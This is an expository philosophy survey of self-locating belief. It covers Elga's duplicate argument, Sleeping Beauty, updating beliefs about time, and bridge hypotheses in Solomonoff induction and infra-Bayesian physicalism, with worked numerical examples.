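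Elga argues that Dr. Evil should have credence 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and so has good reason to surrender. His argument relies on the principle that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, where "similar" means belonging to the same world state and being subjectively indistinguishable. This is narrower than a rule that gives equal credence to any possibilities the agent can't tell apart, so it doesn't determine how likely the message is to be true or how credence in heads wakings compares with credence in tails wakings.

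Elga supports the principle with a chain of cases. Someone duplicates Al while he sleeps and tosses a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate then wake, and neither knows which of the two he is. Let *a* be the credence one of them has that he is Al. The coin toss is independent of who he is, so his credence in "heads and I am Al" is 0.1*a*, and his credence in "tails and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − *a*).

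Now suppose that only one of them wakes, Al on heads and the duplicate on tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes should plainly have a credence of 10% in heads. He knows that one of the two combinations above is true, so Elga reasons that in the original case, the credence in heads *given* that one of them is true should also be 10%. This means

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is *a* = 1/2. The same argument works for any other chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1.

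### Whether any division is required

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that nothing requires Dr. Evil to choose 1/2. Suppose I wake without an alarm and don't know the time. My uncertainty about the time is only *superficially* self-locating, because it is about when a particular human body woke up. Anyone else could have the same uncertainty about me, and facts about sleep bear on the answer. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is *purely* self-locating, because all the facts about the two men are settled and no process placed a person in one body or the other.

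Adlam thinks this undermines indifference. We could describe the outcomes of a die roll as the six faces or as "1" and "not 1", but nobody should give "1" and "not 1" a half each. We choose the six faces because of how people make and throw dice, and we change our credences if we find that a die is weighted. Equal credences are a good guess about the process that produces an outcome. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes 2026) gives the example of a jar with 43 red marbles out of 100. That 43% isn't the probability of anything until someone draws a marble, and it is the wrong probability if the person drawing prefers red ones. Where there is no draw, Adlam and Barandes see nothing that could make equal credences right or wrong.

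The coma argument fails on this view because it moves from superficial to pure self-location. When only one man wakes, the coin determines who he is, so its 10% chance of heads applies directly. When both wake, *a* could be anything. If it were 0.8, the credence in heads given that one of the two combinations holds would be 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Adlam sees no reason why this must equal the credence of the man who wakes alone. This seems a fair criticism of the argument as a proof, but accepting it means giving up the usual link between a conditional credence and what one should believe after learning the condition.

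Defenders of equal division often appeal to how many people would be right. If 90% of the prisoners in a dungeon are in blue cells and they all guess "blue", 90% of them will be right. Adlam asks why a prisoner should care how the others do. Suppose five copies of me wake from a year-long coma with the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Copies with higher numbers have been fed more, so that each copy's mass is proportional to her number. They can't tell how heavy they are, and each has to guess her number. If I care equally about all of them, they should all guess 1, because two of the five will be right. If I care about them in proportion to their mass, 10/18 of my concern goes to the copy with 10, so they should all guess 10. Adlam concludes that purely self-locating credences only reflect how much an agent cares about each of the people she might be, and that nobody is irrational for caring differently.

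Adlam's view that any credence is allowed is hard to accept in lopsided cases. If I know that nobody with experiences exactly like mine is a simulation, I can be certain that I am not one. If I then learn that one in a thousand of them is, it seems that I should still be almost certain. Adlam replies that my earlier certainty rested on a claim about the world, that simulations don't have experiences like mine, and that this claim is now false, not just slightly less probable. That explains why I was certain before. But if all thousand of us became 99% confident of being the simulation, 999 of us would be badly wrong, and Adlam can only reply that we don't have to care about the accuracy of the whole group.

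If Adlam is right, the presumptuous philosopher was wrong to draw conclusions about physics from his own existence, whichever rule he used. It is less clear whether her view covers the doomsday argument. She counts it as pure self-location, but her own definition requires observers who are subjectively identical, and people born in different centuries are not.

Adlam keeps the ordinary constraints on credences about the world, so she suggests fixing those credences first and then dividing each world's credence among its places however the agent likes. The compartmentalized rule is one way of doing this, and she thinks the double halfers are right about Sleeping Beauty. But the problem in Conitzer's example arises when Beauty eliminates the world in which nobody sees heads, regardless of how she divides her credence within a world. Adlam would therefore apparently also have to say that Beauty's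 credence in matching coins is 1/3 whichever side she sees.

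## Update beliefs about time and place

Anyone who keeps track of time has to revise their beliefs about when and where they are. Someone who is certain that it is noon should soon stop believing it, but if she updates by conditionalization, she stays certain. Because her credence in "it is noon" is 1, her credence in "it is noon and E" equals her credence in E, whatever E is, and dividing the first by the second gives 1 again. When the clock reaches 12:01, conditionalization is undefined, because at noon she had a credence of 0 in "the clock now shows 12:01" and the rule would require dividing by that 0.

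An agent who was certain at noon that "it is noon" must later give up that belief, though she hasn't made a mistake or forgotten anything. The belief was true when she held it and is false now, whereas "the coin landed heads" keeps its truth value once the coin has landed. Conditionalizing can't remove her certainty, because a credence of 1 survives conditionalizing on any proposition. Jeffrey's rule also leaves certainties unchanged. Schoenfield's rule, on which an agent conditionalizes on having learned something, has the same problem, and Bradley argues in *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning* that it is not a solution.

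### Shift, then condition

A natural repair is to move the old credences forward in time before updating on the new evidence. If she was certain that it was noon and is certain that an hour has passed, she moves her whole credence from noon to 1 p.m. If she is unsure what time it was or how much time has passed, she spreads her credence over the possible current times.

Suppose a woman lies down for a nap with a credence of 0.6 that it is noon and 0.4 that it is 1 p.m. She thinks she will sleep for one hour with probability 0.75 and two hours with probability 0.25, whatever the time is now. When she wakes, she sees that a shop that is always shut at 1 p.m. is open, so she rules out that time.

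| She lay down at | She slept for | It is now | Credence after the shift | Credence after ruling out 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1 hour | 1 p.m. | 0.45 | 0 |
| Noon | 2 hours | 2 p.m. | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 1 p.m. | 1 hour | 2 p.m. | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 1 p.m. | 2 hours | 3 p.m. | 0.10 | 0.18 |

After the shift, her credence is 0.45 in 1 p.m., 0.45 in 2 p.m. and 0.10 in 3 p.m. She then conditionalizes on "it is not 1 p.m.", which gives about 82% for 2 p.m. and 18% for 3 p.m. If she had conditionalized her original credences instead, she would have become certain that it was noon.

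The evidence also changes her beliefs about the past. Her credence that she slept for two hours rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and her credence that she lay down at noon falls from 0.6 to 0.27. The caretaker updated in the same two steps when his building could turn cold overnight.

### Where the estimate of elapsed time comes from

*Updating as Communication* (Moss 2012) compares updating to receiving a message from your earlier self. If a friend wrote "it is noon" an hour ago, you would work out what her message implies about the present rather than conclude that it is noon now. In Moss's account, you first use what you recall from your earlier self to form hypothetical credences, and then change these to reflect what you have learned since.

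Schwarz argues in *Belief update* that the estimate of how much time has passed must not come from the later self. Suppose doctors are about to put you into a coma. You are 90% confident that they will wake you after a week and 10% confident that it will be after a day. You already know that your sense of time doesn't work properly in comas, and that when you wake, it will feel as though only a day or two has passed. The feeling is therefore no evidence about how long you slept, and you should still be 90% confident that it was a week.

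Now suppose you use the feeling to decide how far to shift your credences, giving 90% to one day, 5% to two days and 1% to a week. Your credence that the coma lasts a week and that a week has passed is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Your credence that it lasts a day and that a day has passed is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Because you have just woken, you rule out the days when you would still be unconscious, which held most of your credence in a week-long coma. Your credence in a week-long coma therefore drops from 0.9 to 0.009/0.099, or about 0.09.

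Schwarz instead shifts each possibility to the next moment at which the agent receives information. In the possibilities with a week-long coma, that moment is a week away, and in the others it is a day away. The feeling of having slept for a day then counts as evidence like any other, and has no effect because you were sure to have it either way. Schwarz, in *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, writes the rule as a formula. In words, it is

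new credence in A = old credence that A will be true when information next arrives, given that E will be true then.

For the woman who took a nap, the combined rule gives the figures in the table, provided 0.75 and 0.25 are what she expected before she fell asleep. In *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012), Schwarz argues that the well-known arguments for conditionalization lead to this rule once we allow beliefs about one's location.

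Schwarz suspects that people find the other approach natural because they picture their earlier credences as those of an expert. If an expert believes that it is raining where she is, you can't tell whether it is raining where you are unless you also know something about where she is relative to you. But your earlier credences are your own, so you can revise them without first working out whose they are or how you are related to them. This is a good reply for an agent whose beliefs develop without a break, but it is less helpful for Beauty. After she goes to sleep on Sunday, she will next receive information on Monday morning however the coin lands, so the formula would make her certain on waking that it is Monday. By Tuesday the drug has erased her Monday credences, so she can't revise those, and if she starts again from Sunday's, she will be wrongly certain that it is Monday.

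### Claims that don't change with time

One can also keep conditionalization but restrict when it applies. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, uses it only when the agent is still certain of everything she was certain of before. In other cases, he rewrites claims whose truth changes over time as claims whose truth stays fixed, and conditionalizes on those.

For example, Olga wakes one morning and sees her clock blinking 6 a.m. The blinking means it reset during the night, but she is certain it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again it is blinking 2 p.m. She can't conditionalize on "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", because the first time she woke she was certain that this was false. But she knows that "now" referred then to the first time she woke and refers now to the second. So her credence that it is now afternoon should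 equal her earlier credence that it would be afternoon *the second time she woke*, given that the clock would read 2 p.m. then. In Titelbaum's framework, these conditional credences about timeless claims stay fixed.

Beauty can't do this, because when she wakes she has no description that she is certain picks out only today. Titelbaum added coloured paper to her story to give her one. When she sees red, today is "the red-paper day", and there is only one of those. She can then conditionalize her Sunday credences on being awake on that day, which gives the 1/3 he was arguing for. According to Schwarz's *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, the most popular rule among philosophers treats such cases similarly. If the evidence can't occur more than once in any world, the agent starts by conditionalizing on what it implies about the world.

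Titelbaum has another argument that doesn't involve a piece of paper. Suppose the experimenters will tell Beauty on Monday night that it is Monday. She knows the day on both Sunday night and Monday night, and she learns nothing about the coin in between, so her credence in heads should be the same at both times. She loses no certainties between Monday morning and Monday night, so she can conditionalize on "today is Monday". This rules out the possibility that the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday, which raises her credence in heads. Her credence must therefore have been lower on Monday morning than on Sunday night. The argument doesn't assume that the two tails wakings are equally likely, and it doesn't use the chance of a coin that nobody has tossed yet.

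Nick Bostrom objected to the step from morning to night. Beauty learns that it is Monday, but she also learns "I have been told today that it is Monday", and he saw no reason why her credence in heads should go up given both facts. Titelbaum replies that this extra claim only records that time has passed. Beauty is certain in the morning that it is false and certain at night that it is true. His reply relies on the principle that adding a claim to a model never changes the results if, at each time, the agent is certain that it has the same truth value as some claim already in the model. He proves this for models in which no certainty is lost. For other models, his main support is that the principle gives the right answers in uncontroversial cases like Olga's. A halfer can therefore still reject the principle, but would need to explain why it works for Olga and not for Beauty.

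### Whole histories and the moments in them

*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2004) keeps the probabilities of whole histories fixed. In its model, a *run* is a complete history of a system, and a *point* is a run together with a time. For all the agent knows, it could be at any point where it would have the same perceptions and memories as it has now.

If the agent always knows the time, each run contains at most one point that fits its evidence, so it can conditionalize as usual on the runs that fit. Without a clock, several points in the same run may fit the evidence, and the probabilities of the runs don't determine how to weigh those points. If the agent divides each run's probability among the points in it that fit the evidence, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, as under the compartmentalized rule. If it gives each of those points the full probability of its run and then rescales,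 her credence is 1/3.

Halpern concludes that the difficulty comes less from forgetting than from *asynchrony*, meaning that the agent doesn't always know what time it is. Titelbaum also thinks that forgetting isn't essential. The experimenters could wake Beauty only once and, if the coin lands tails, wake a perfect copy of her at the same time in an identical room. Neither has forgotten anything, but the word Beauty can't replace with a description is now "I" instead of "today".

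### If only present evidence matters

Some philosophers doubt that your earlier credences should constrain what you believe now. On their view, your beliefs should depend only on your current evidence, including what you seem to remember. You start from credences over centred worlds that reflect how evidence bears on hypotheses in general, and condition them on everything you now know. Caie points out in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief* that this avoids the problem of lost certainties. Your starting credence that it is noon is less than 1, so you can believe at one time that it is noon and later that it is 1 p.m.

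For the woman who took a nap, using only present evidence can give the same answer as shifting her old credences. Her memory of the light when she lay down and her knowledge of how long she usually sleeps may support the same 82% for 2 p.m. The two approaches differ if she has forgotten why she was 60% confident that it was noon. The forgotten reasons still affect the result if she shifts her old credences, but if she uses only present evidence, they affect it only to the extent that she has some trace of them, such as a memory of having been fairly confident.

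David Builes (2020), in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, argues that people who hold this view should also hold that essentially self-locating information never bears on what the world is like. Titelbaum had set out to refute a thesis of this kind, though he grants that it is attractive. Suppose you are at home in the dark, watching a film you know by heart. You learn that time is passing but nothing about the world, so it seems that your beliefs about the world should stay the same. Titelbaum objects that Beauty's credence in heads should change even though she has learned only where she is in time.

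Builes's view would leave Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. Titelbaum's argument about Monday morning and Monday night doesn't refute this by itself, because it assumes that Beauty's credences at night depend on her credences that morning. Someone who thinks only present evidence matters can reject that assumption, but then conditionalization no longer governs even a change in which Beauty loses no certainties and only learns what day it is.

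### Losing certainty without losing a memory

Shifting can't repair every failure of conditionalization. Frank Arntzenius (2003), in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*, describes a traveller to Shangri-La whose route is decided by the guardians' toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, she goes through the mountains. If it lands tails, she goes by sea, and when she arrives the guardians replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. If the coin in fact lands heads, she is certain of this on the mountain road, because she can see where she is. But after she arrives, she should realise that she would have the same memories if she had come by sea, so her credence in heads should fall to 1/2. She loses this certainty about the world even though nobody has interfered with her memory.

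Moving her credences forward in time doesn't change how likely she thinks heads is, so the two-step rule would keep her certain of heads. One could accept this, since her memories are real and she did learn how the coin landed. But a traveller who came by sea would feel just as entitled to be certain of heads, and she would be wrong. Titelbaum says his framework can handle Arntzenius's examples. If we compare her arrival with the time before the coin toss and ignore the journey, she has lost no certainties, and she always knew that she would arrive with memories of the mountains. Her credence in heads should therefore be 1/2, as it was before the toss.

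The case is also a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, which requires your credence in something to be *x* today if you are sure that it will be *x* tomorrow. The traveller on the mountain road knows that her credence in heads will soon be 1/2, but it should still be 1 while she can see the mountains. Thirders have to reject the principle for Beauty too, because she knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 when she wakes.

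Another of Arntzenius's cases involves a prisoner who keeps all his memories but has no clock. If a coin lands tails, his light will go out at midnight, and if it lands heads, it will stay on all night. At 6 p.m. he knows the time, and his credence in heads is 1/2. He also knows that by 11:30 he will have lost track of time and will think there is a 20% chance that midnight has passed. At 11:30 he sees that the light is on. This rules out the possibility that midnight has passed and the coin landed tails, which had a credence of 0.1, so his credence in heads rises to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. He could have predicted this at 6 p.m., but he would have been wrong to raise his credence then, because the light would be on at 11:30 however the coin landed.

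Reflection follows from the ordinary rules of probability if an agent is certain that she will keep her memories and will conditionalize on whichever member of a partition turns out to be true. The traveller and the prisoner don't meet this condition. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* generalizes Reflection to cover forgetting and beliefs about the present time, and uses Shangri-La as one of its examples.

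An agent can also have reason to doubt her own thinking. Topey's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location* describes a pilot, Aisha, who calculates on Monday morning that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airstrip. She also has evidence that she is short of oxygen, and pilots in this condition get such calculations right only half the time. It seems clear that she should become less confident about the fuel. But on Sunday night, when her thinking was unimpaired, supposing that she would be short of oxygen on Monday wouldn't have made her doubt what the fuel figures implied. So on Monday, if she updates by conditionalizing, she will stay confident.

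If she treats her evidence as "I am short of oxygen *now*" and conditionalizes Sunday's credences on it, she stays certain that it is Sunday night. Topey thinks the evidence about the oxygen doesn't have to be self-locating. Her background knowledge of the time has changed, and on Monday she knows that the person with impaired reasoning is the one now doing the calculation. He argues that any reasonable account of how beliefs about time change will let her lower her confidence.

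### When people can agree to disagree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same credences and conditionalize can't "agree to disagree". If their credences in some claim are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on, then those credences are equal. Caie shows that this result can fail when the starting credences cover centred worlds, even for claims about the world.

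His counterexample uses only two worlds and two people, Ann and Ben. Both people exist in both worlds, and both start with these credences, which leave each unsure whether they are Ann or Ben.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| I am Ann | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| I am Ben | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Ann learns that she is Ann and conditionalizes, so her credence in world 1 becomes (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. Ben learns that he is Ben, and his credence in world 1 becomes 3/4. Each knows all of the other's evidence and credences, and talking will not bring them closer to agreement. They disagree because the starting credences make "I am Ann" evidence for world 2 and "I am Ben" evidence for world 1.

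These starting credences look arbitrary. If each cell were 1/4, both people would end up at 1/2, and Caie proves that some starting credences guarantee agreement about the world in general. But people can reach such a disagreement by following rules that philosophers take seriously. In the rooms example, under SSA, a woman who learns that she is in room 1 has credence 9/10 in heads. Someone outside who already knew that room 1 would be occupied either way learns nothing about the coin by meeting her there, so their credence stays at 1/2.

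In *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, Caie argues that this should worry us. He finds it very plausible that at least one rational way of updating would guarantee agreement about the world among people who have pooled everything they know. Given his account of what such pooling involves, this requirement conflicts with an updating procedure based on indifference and with both standard answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. A thirder can avoid the conflict by adding conditions on what counts as pooling information, but Caie replies that this would implausibly limit when one person can pass evidence to another. Someone who instead accepts the disagreement has to say that a person can have evidence about the world that she can't share, however carefully she describes it.

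### When the ordinary rule is safe

Before using conditionalization, a modeller can check that the agent is still certain of everything she was certain of earlier. The check should fail even if she has only become unsure of something. Titelbaum considers a laxer test that would allow conditionalization unless some credence went from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. When Olga first wakes, she is certain that it isn't afternoon, but the second time she wakes, she is unsure. If the model leaves out what the clock reads *now*, none of her credences goes from one extreme to the other, so the laxer test would let her conditionalize. She would then stay certain that it isn't afternoon.

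A lost certainty is harmless if the agent can replace "now", "here" and "I" with descriptions that she is sure are correct. Titelbaum gives the example of Marilynn, who knows that someone has thrown a fair die and then hears over a loudspeaker that the result is odd. Her credence in a three rises from 1/6 to 1/3. She also goes from being certain that the announcement hasn't happened yet to being certain that it has. But she knows at each stage whether it has happened, so the modeller can leave this change out of the model. The caretaker's two gauge readings were also harmless, because he always knew which was the first.

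A reliable clock and an intact memory are good signs, but the agent must also know that she has them. The traveller had to give up a certainty even though her memory was intact, because she couldn't tell that it was. If the modeller isn't sure whether a claim about time matters, Titelbaum recommends adding it to the model and checking whether the same results follow. If they don't, the model without the claim isn't reliable.

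Suppose the caretaker's credence that his building is cold is 0.2 when he falls ill and goes to bed, and that a warm building still turns cold with probability 0.1 each night. If he knows when he wakes that he slept through one night, his credence should be 0.28, as before. If he knows that he slept through two, it should be 0.352. If he thought one night and two nights equally likely beforehand and has no evidence about which it was, his credence before he looks at the gauge should be the average, 0.316.

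## Connect a model of the world to the agent's observations

When the caretaker looks at his gauge, his model already contains the probability of each reading in a cold building and in a warm one. The modeller could write these probabilities down because the model has only two world states and everyone knows which object is the gauge. A complete physical description of the building would instead give the position and motion of every particle. It would settle everything that happens there, including in the caretaker's head, but it wouldn't contain the statement "he sees the word 'cold'". To predict what he will see, we also have to know which particles belong to him and which arrangements of them amount to seeing "cold". A *bridge hypothesis* supplies this information by stating which events in a modelled world produce the agent's observations.

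The link between a model of the world and an agent's observations can be far more complicated than the physics. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of artificial agents, made this point in an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Physicists' theories of particles or quantum fields can be short and elegant, but they don't describe what someone will see when she turns her head two degrees to the right. Translating from fields to the image in an eye or a camera is extremely complex.

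### Simple physics or a simple bridge

Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, uses that name for an open problem, which is how to build a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it reasons about. One of his examples is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees colours in groups of four. So far it has seen

cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta

cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

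cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta

cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai supposes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is black, white or grey and changes according to fixed rules. The four colours in each group come from the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

Two hypotheses fit all sixteen colours. The first has a simple bridge, in which black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, but its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles normally swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third. On the second hypothesis, grey and white neighbours swap and nothing else happens, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. It matters how much credence each hypothesis gets, because they predict different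 colours for Cai to see later.

We can weight each one by the number of bits it takes to write down, halving the weight for every extra bit. Suppose the lengths are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Physics | Bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bridge | 20 bits | 5 bits | 25 bits |
| Simple physics | 12 bits | 15 bits | 27 bits |

The first hypothesis is 2 bits shorter, so it gets 4 times the weight. If Cai considers no other hypotheses, its credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Cai would have favoured the second hypothesis by 256 to 1 if it had counted only the physics, and the first by 1,024 to 1 if it had counted only the bridge.

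Counting the length of only one part would also allow absurd hypotheses. If the bridge's length didn't count, Cai could suppose that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If only the bridge's length counted, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects exactly like its own experiences. Adding the two lengths rules out both extremes, but it doesn't settle close cases, because writing the hypotheses in a different language could easily reverse a difference of 2 bits.

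A designer who builds one fixed bridge into the agent needs to be certain which physical theory is true and how the agent's perceptions arise from its hardware. If she is wrong, or if someone later replaces the hardware, the agent can never correct the bridge. People also had to learn what the brain does. Aristotle thought it cooled the blood, and it took a lot of observation to find out otherwise.

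### The towel over the camera

Solomonoff induction already counts the length of the bridge. Each program has to print the agent's observations, so a program that simulates a physical world must also find the agent's camera in it and translate what the camera records. This might be enough, because although a 1,000-bit bridge puts the right program at a disadvantage, the agent makes only a limited number of bad predictions before the evidence makes up for it.

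Kosoy thinks a problem remains, and gives Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over an artificial agent's camera, which turns every pixel black. The agent now considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. This is implausible as physics, because the constants of nature don't depend on what one particular camera records. But "all pixels are black" is a very short description of an observation, so a program that prints observations needs only a few extra bits to treat that event as special.

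Suppose the exception needs 10 bits. The strange program then has 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary one. If we had to write the same exception into the laws of physics, we would also have to specify the camera in terms of particles. If that took 300 bits, the weight would be about 1 in 10^90. The two programs make the same predictions until the pixels first go black, so no earlier evidence can change the ratio between them. An agent that has already been under a towel can rule out this exception, but not similar ones for the many other simple events it hasn't yet experienced. A chance of 1 in 1,024 could matter a great deal if the agent is deciding whether to do something irreversible.

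A bridge that takes many bits to describe can also favour the hypothesis that the agent is in a simulation. Suppose it takes 300 bits to find the agent's camera in an ordinary physical world, but only 100 bits to find the output of a computer simulating that camera, because the simulators have put the output somewhere easy to describe. The simulation hypothesis then gets more weight unless describing the simulators' world takes at least 200 bits more than describing ours.

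Kosoy also objects that agents that define everything by their own observations can't ask what led to their existence, because their hypotheses begin with their first observation. We do ask this about ourselves, and we count it in the theory of evolution's favour that it partly explains why we exist. Bensinger calls these agents "Cartesian", because they assume a strict boundary between themselves and the world.

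### A theory and an assumption about who we are

A bridge also has to pick out one observer, and in a large universe many observers might fit. *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) objects to the common practice of rejecting a cosmological theory because it would make humans unusual. Suppose one theory predicts that a vast population of intelligent creatures lives in Jupiter's atmosphere, and another predicts none. If the first theory is true, most intelligent beings in the solar system are Jovians and we are atypical. Hartle and Srednicki thought it would be absurd to reject the theory for this reason without looking at Jupiter. No physical process picked us at random from everyone in the solar system, so the fact that we are human is not evidence against the Jovians.

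This amounts to rejecting the self-sampling assumption with a reference class that includes Jovians. But we can't avoid every assumption of this kind. If a universe is large enough, it may contain many exact copies of everything we have observed so far, and the copies may go on to see different things. *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2010) separates *third-person* probabilities, which are about what the universe contains, from *first-person* probabilities, which are about what we will see. A physical theory gives only the first kind. To get the second, Hartle and Srednicki add a *xerographic distribution*, which gives the probability that we are each of the copies. In a given universe,

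probability that we see E = sum over copies of (probability that we are this copy × chance that this copy sees E).

They call a theory together with such a distribution a *framework*, and propose that scientists test whole frameworks. The idea that we are equally likely to be any of the copies is then one hypothesis among others. If a framework makes bad predictions, the physics or the assumption about which copy we are may be wrong.

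### Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists need such an assumption because of *Boltzmann brains*, which form when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement, with memories of a life that never took place. Most fall apart almost at once. Such an accident is extremely unlikely at any given time and place. But if the universe lasts forever, or for a very long time, and random fluctuations never stop, Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Some of them will have exactly your present experiences, and Elga's principle that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence then implies that you are almost certainly one of them.

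To illustrate Hartle and Srednicki's test, suppose a short-lived universe contains only ordinary observers, while in a long-lived one, 999 of every 1,000 observers with our present experiences are Boltzmann brains. An ordinary observer is certain to have an ordinary next minute, and a Boltzmann brain is certain not to. We start with equal credence in four frameworks.

| Universe | Assumption about who we are | Credence before | Chance of an ordinary minute | Credence after |
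|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | Any copy, equally likely | 0.25 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Short-lived | An ordinary observer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Long-lived | Any copy, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Long-lived | An ordinary observer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.333 |

After an ordinary minute, our credence in the long-lived universe falls from 1/2 to about 1/3. If we had taken for granted that we could be any of the copies, our credence would have fallen to about 0.001, and we would have rejected a physical theory because of an assumption that isn't part of physics.

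The freedom to choose the assumption needs a limit, because otherwise someone could protect any theory by assuming that we are whichever copy saw what we saw. We can treat this like Cai's apricot, by giving less weight to an assumption that takes a long time to state. "We are ordinary observers" is fairly short, though a physicist would still have to define "ordinary".

The test also assumes that we really lived through the minute. A Boltzmann brain can form with a false memory of an ordinary minute, so if only our present evidence counts, we are as likely to be Boltzmann brains after the minute as we were before it. The physicist Sean Carroll calls the difficulty *cognitive instability*. We believe in the long-lived universe because of what we remember learning about physics. If we conclude from this belief that we are probably Boltzmann brains, then those memories are probably false, and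 we lose our reason for the belief. Some cosmologists would therefore reject any theory on which Boltzmann brains are in the majority. But the instability only gives us a reason not to believe that we are Boltzmann brains, and we can also avoid believing it by giving up the assumption that we are equally likely to be any of the copies.

### Looking for one's own program

In 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different kind of bridge, called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The agent knows its own source code. For each hypothesis about the universe, it works out where in that universe the code is running, and with what inputs. Those inputs are what it expects to observe if the hypothesis is true. The designer doesn't have to write a separate bridge for each physical theory.

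The "infra-Bayesian" part describes how the agent represents uncertainty. An agent is smaller than its universe, so it can't hold a complete description of it, and the truth may not be among its hypotheses. Kosoy's agents therefore use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and choose the action whose expected result is best in the worst case. Suppose the caretaker knows only that the probability of a cold building is between 0.2 and 0.7. If burst pipes would cost him 50, doing nothing has an expected loss between 10 and 35. Mending the furnace costs 10, which is less than the worst case of 35, so he mends it.

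Kosoy keeps the whole set rather than averaging it into a single distribution. She explains why to Filan with the example of a sequence of binary digits in which every second digit follows a rule and the others follow no pattern the agent has considered. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have to assign some probabilities to the unpredictable digits, and if these are wrong, it may fail to learn even the rule for the predictable ones. A set of distributions can specify the rule without committing to particular probabilities for the other digits.

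The model also includes uncertainty about computations, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) explains accessibly. A *computational universe* is a list with an answer for every computation the agent cares about, such as 7 × 9, or what the agent's own code does on a certain input. Most of these lists contain wrong answers, and the agent can't tell which one is right without doing the computations. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the lists and the possible physical states. For example, the agent may believe that if a certain program would print 1, a certain lamp is probably lit.

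The *bridge transform* uses this joint belief to work out which computations the universe runs. It pairs each physical state with a set of lists that are all compatible with it. If every list in the set gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, the universe has run that computation. If one list gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. The transform allows a set only if replacing the list the agent supposes to be correct with any other in the set still gives a possibility that the agent's original belief allowed.

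Suppose a single program will print either 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. The lamp is lit with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.9 if it is 1.

| | Chance if the answer is 0 | Chance if the answer is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp is lit | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Lamp is dark | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 0.3. This share of the probability is the same whatever the answer is, so the lamp could have behaved that way without anything running the program. The remaining 0.7 depends on the answer, so the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 0.7. This minimum would be 0 if the lamp behaved the same way for both answers, and 1 if the lamp were always lit for 1 and always dark for 0.

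This approach handles the case where a towel covers the camera. A hypothesis in which physics changes when the camera goes black has to describe the camera, or the agent's whole program, in terms of the physical world, which takes a great many bits. The agent can also make sense of its own origins, because only some universes run its program.

It deals with multiple copies in an unusual way. If the universe runs the same caretaker program on "cold" in North and on "warm" in South, the agent doesn't divide its credence between the two places. It considers only which inputs its program receives somewhere, and how good or bad that would be. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans might need a further theory of which copy "I" will turn out to be. In a universe full of Boltzmann brains, the program would run on practically every input whatever the agent decided. Its choice would make almost no difference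 there, so the agent would base its decision on other hypotheses. This gives it a reason to disregard such universes when it acts, but not to believe they are unlikely.

### The monotonicity problem

The original bridge transform gives a minimum for how much the universe computes but no maximum. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because a closer look at the universe might always reveal more computation. In the lamp example, the probability that the program runs could be anything from 0.7 to 1.

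This limits what an agent can want. Suppose the program simulates someone in pain, and the agent counts it as a loss of 100 if the program runs. The agent judges by the worst case, which is a probability of 1 that the program runs, so its expected loss is 100. If it disconnects the lamp, so that nothing visible depends on the program, the range of probabilities becomes 0 to 1. The worst case is still 1, so the expected loss is still 100. Disconnecting the lamp does matter to an agent that *wants* the program to run, because its worst case would fall from a probability of 0.7 to 0.

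Under the resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, running more computations can never make things worse. The destruction of everything is then the worst possible outcome, and creating another, separate world can never do net harm. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst thing that could happen and can never object to extra copies of itself. If its only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room, it must consider experiencing either room at least as good as experiencing neither, even if the red room is a torture chamber.

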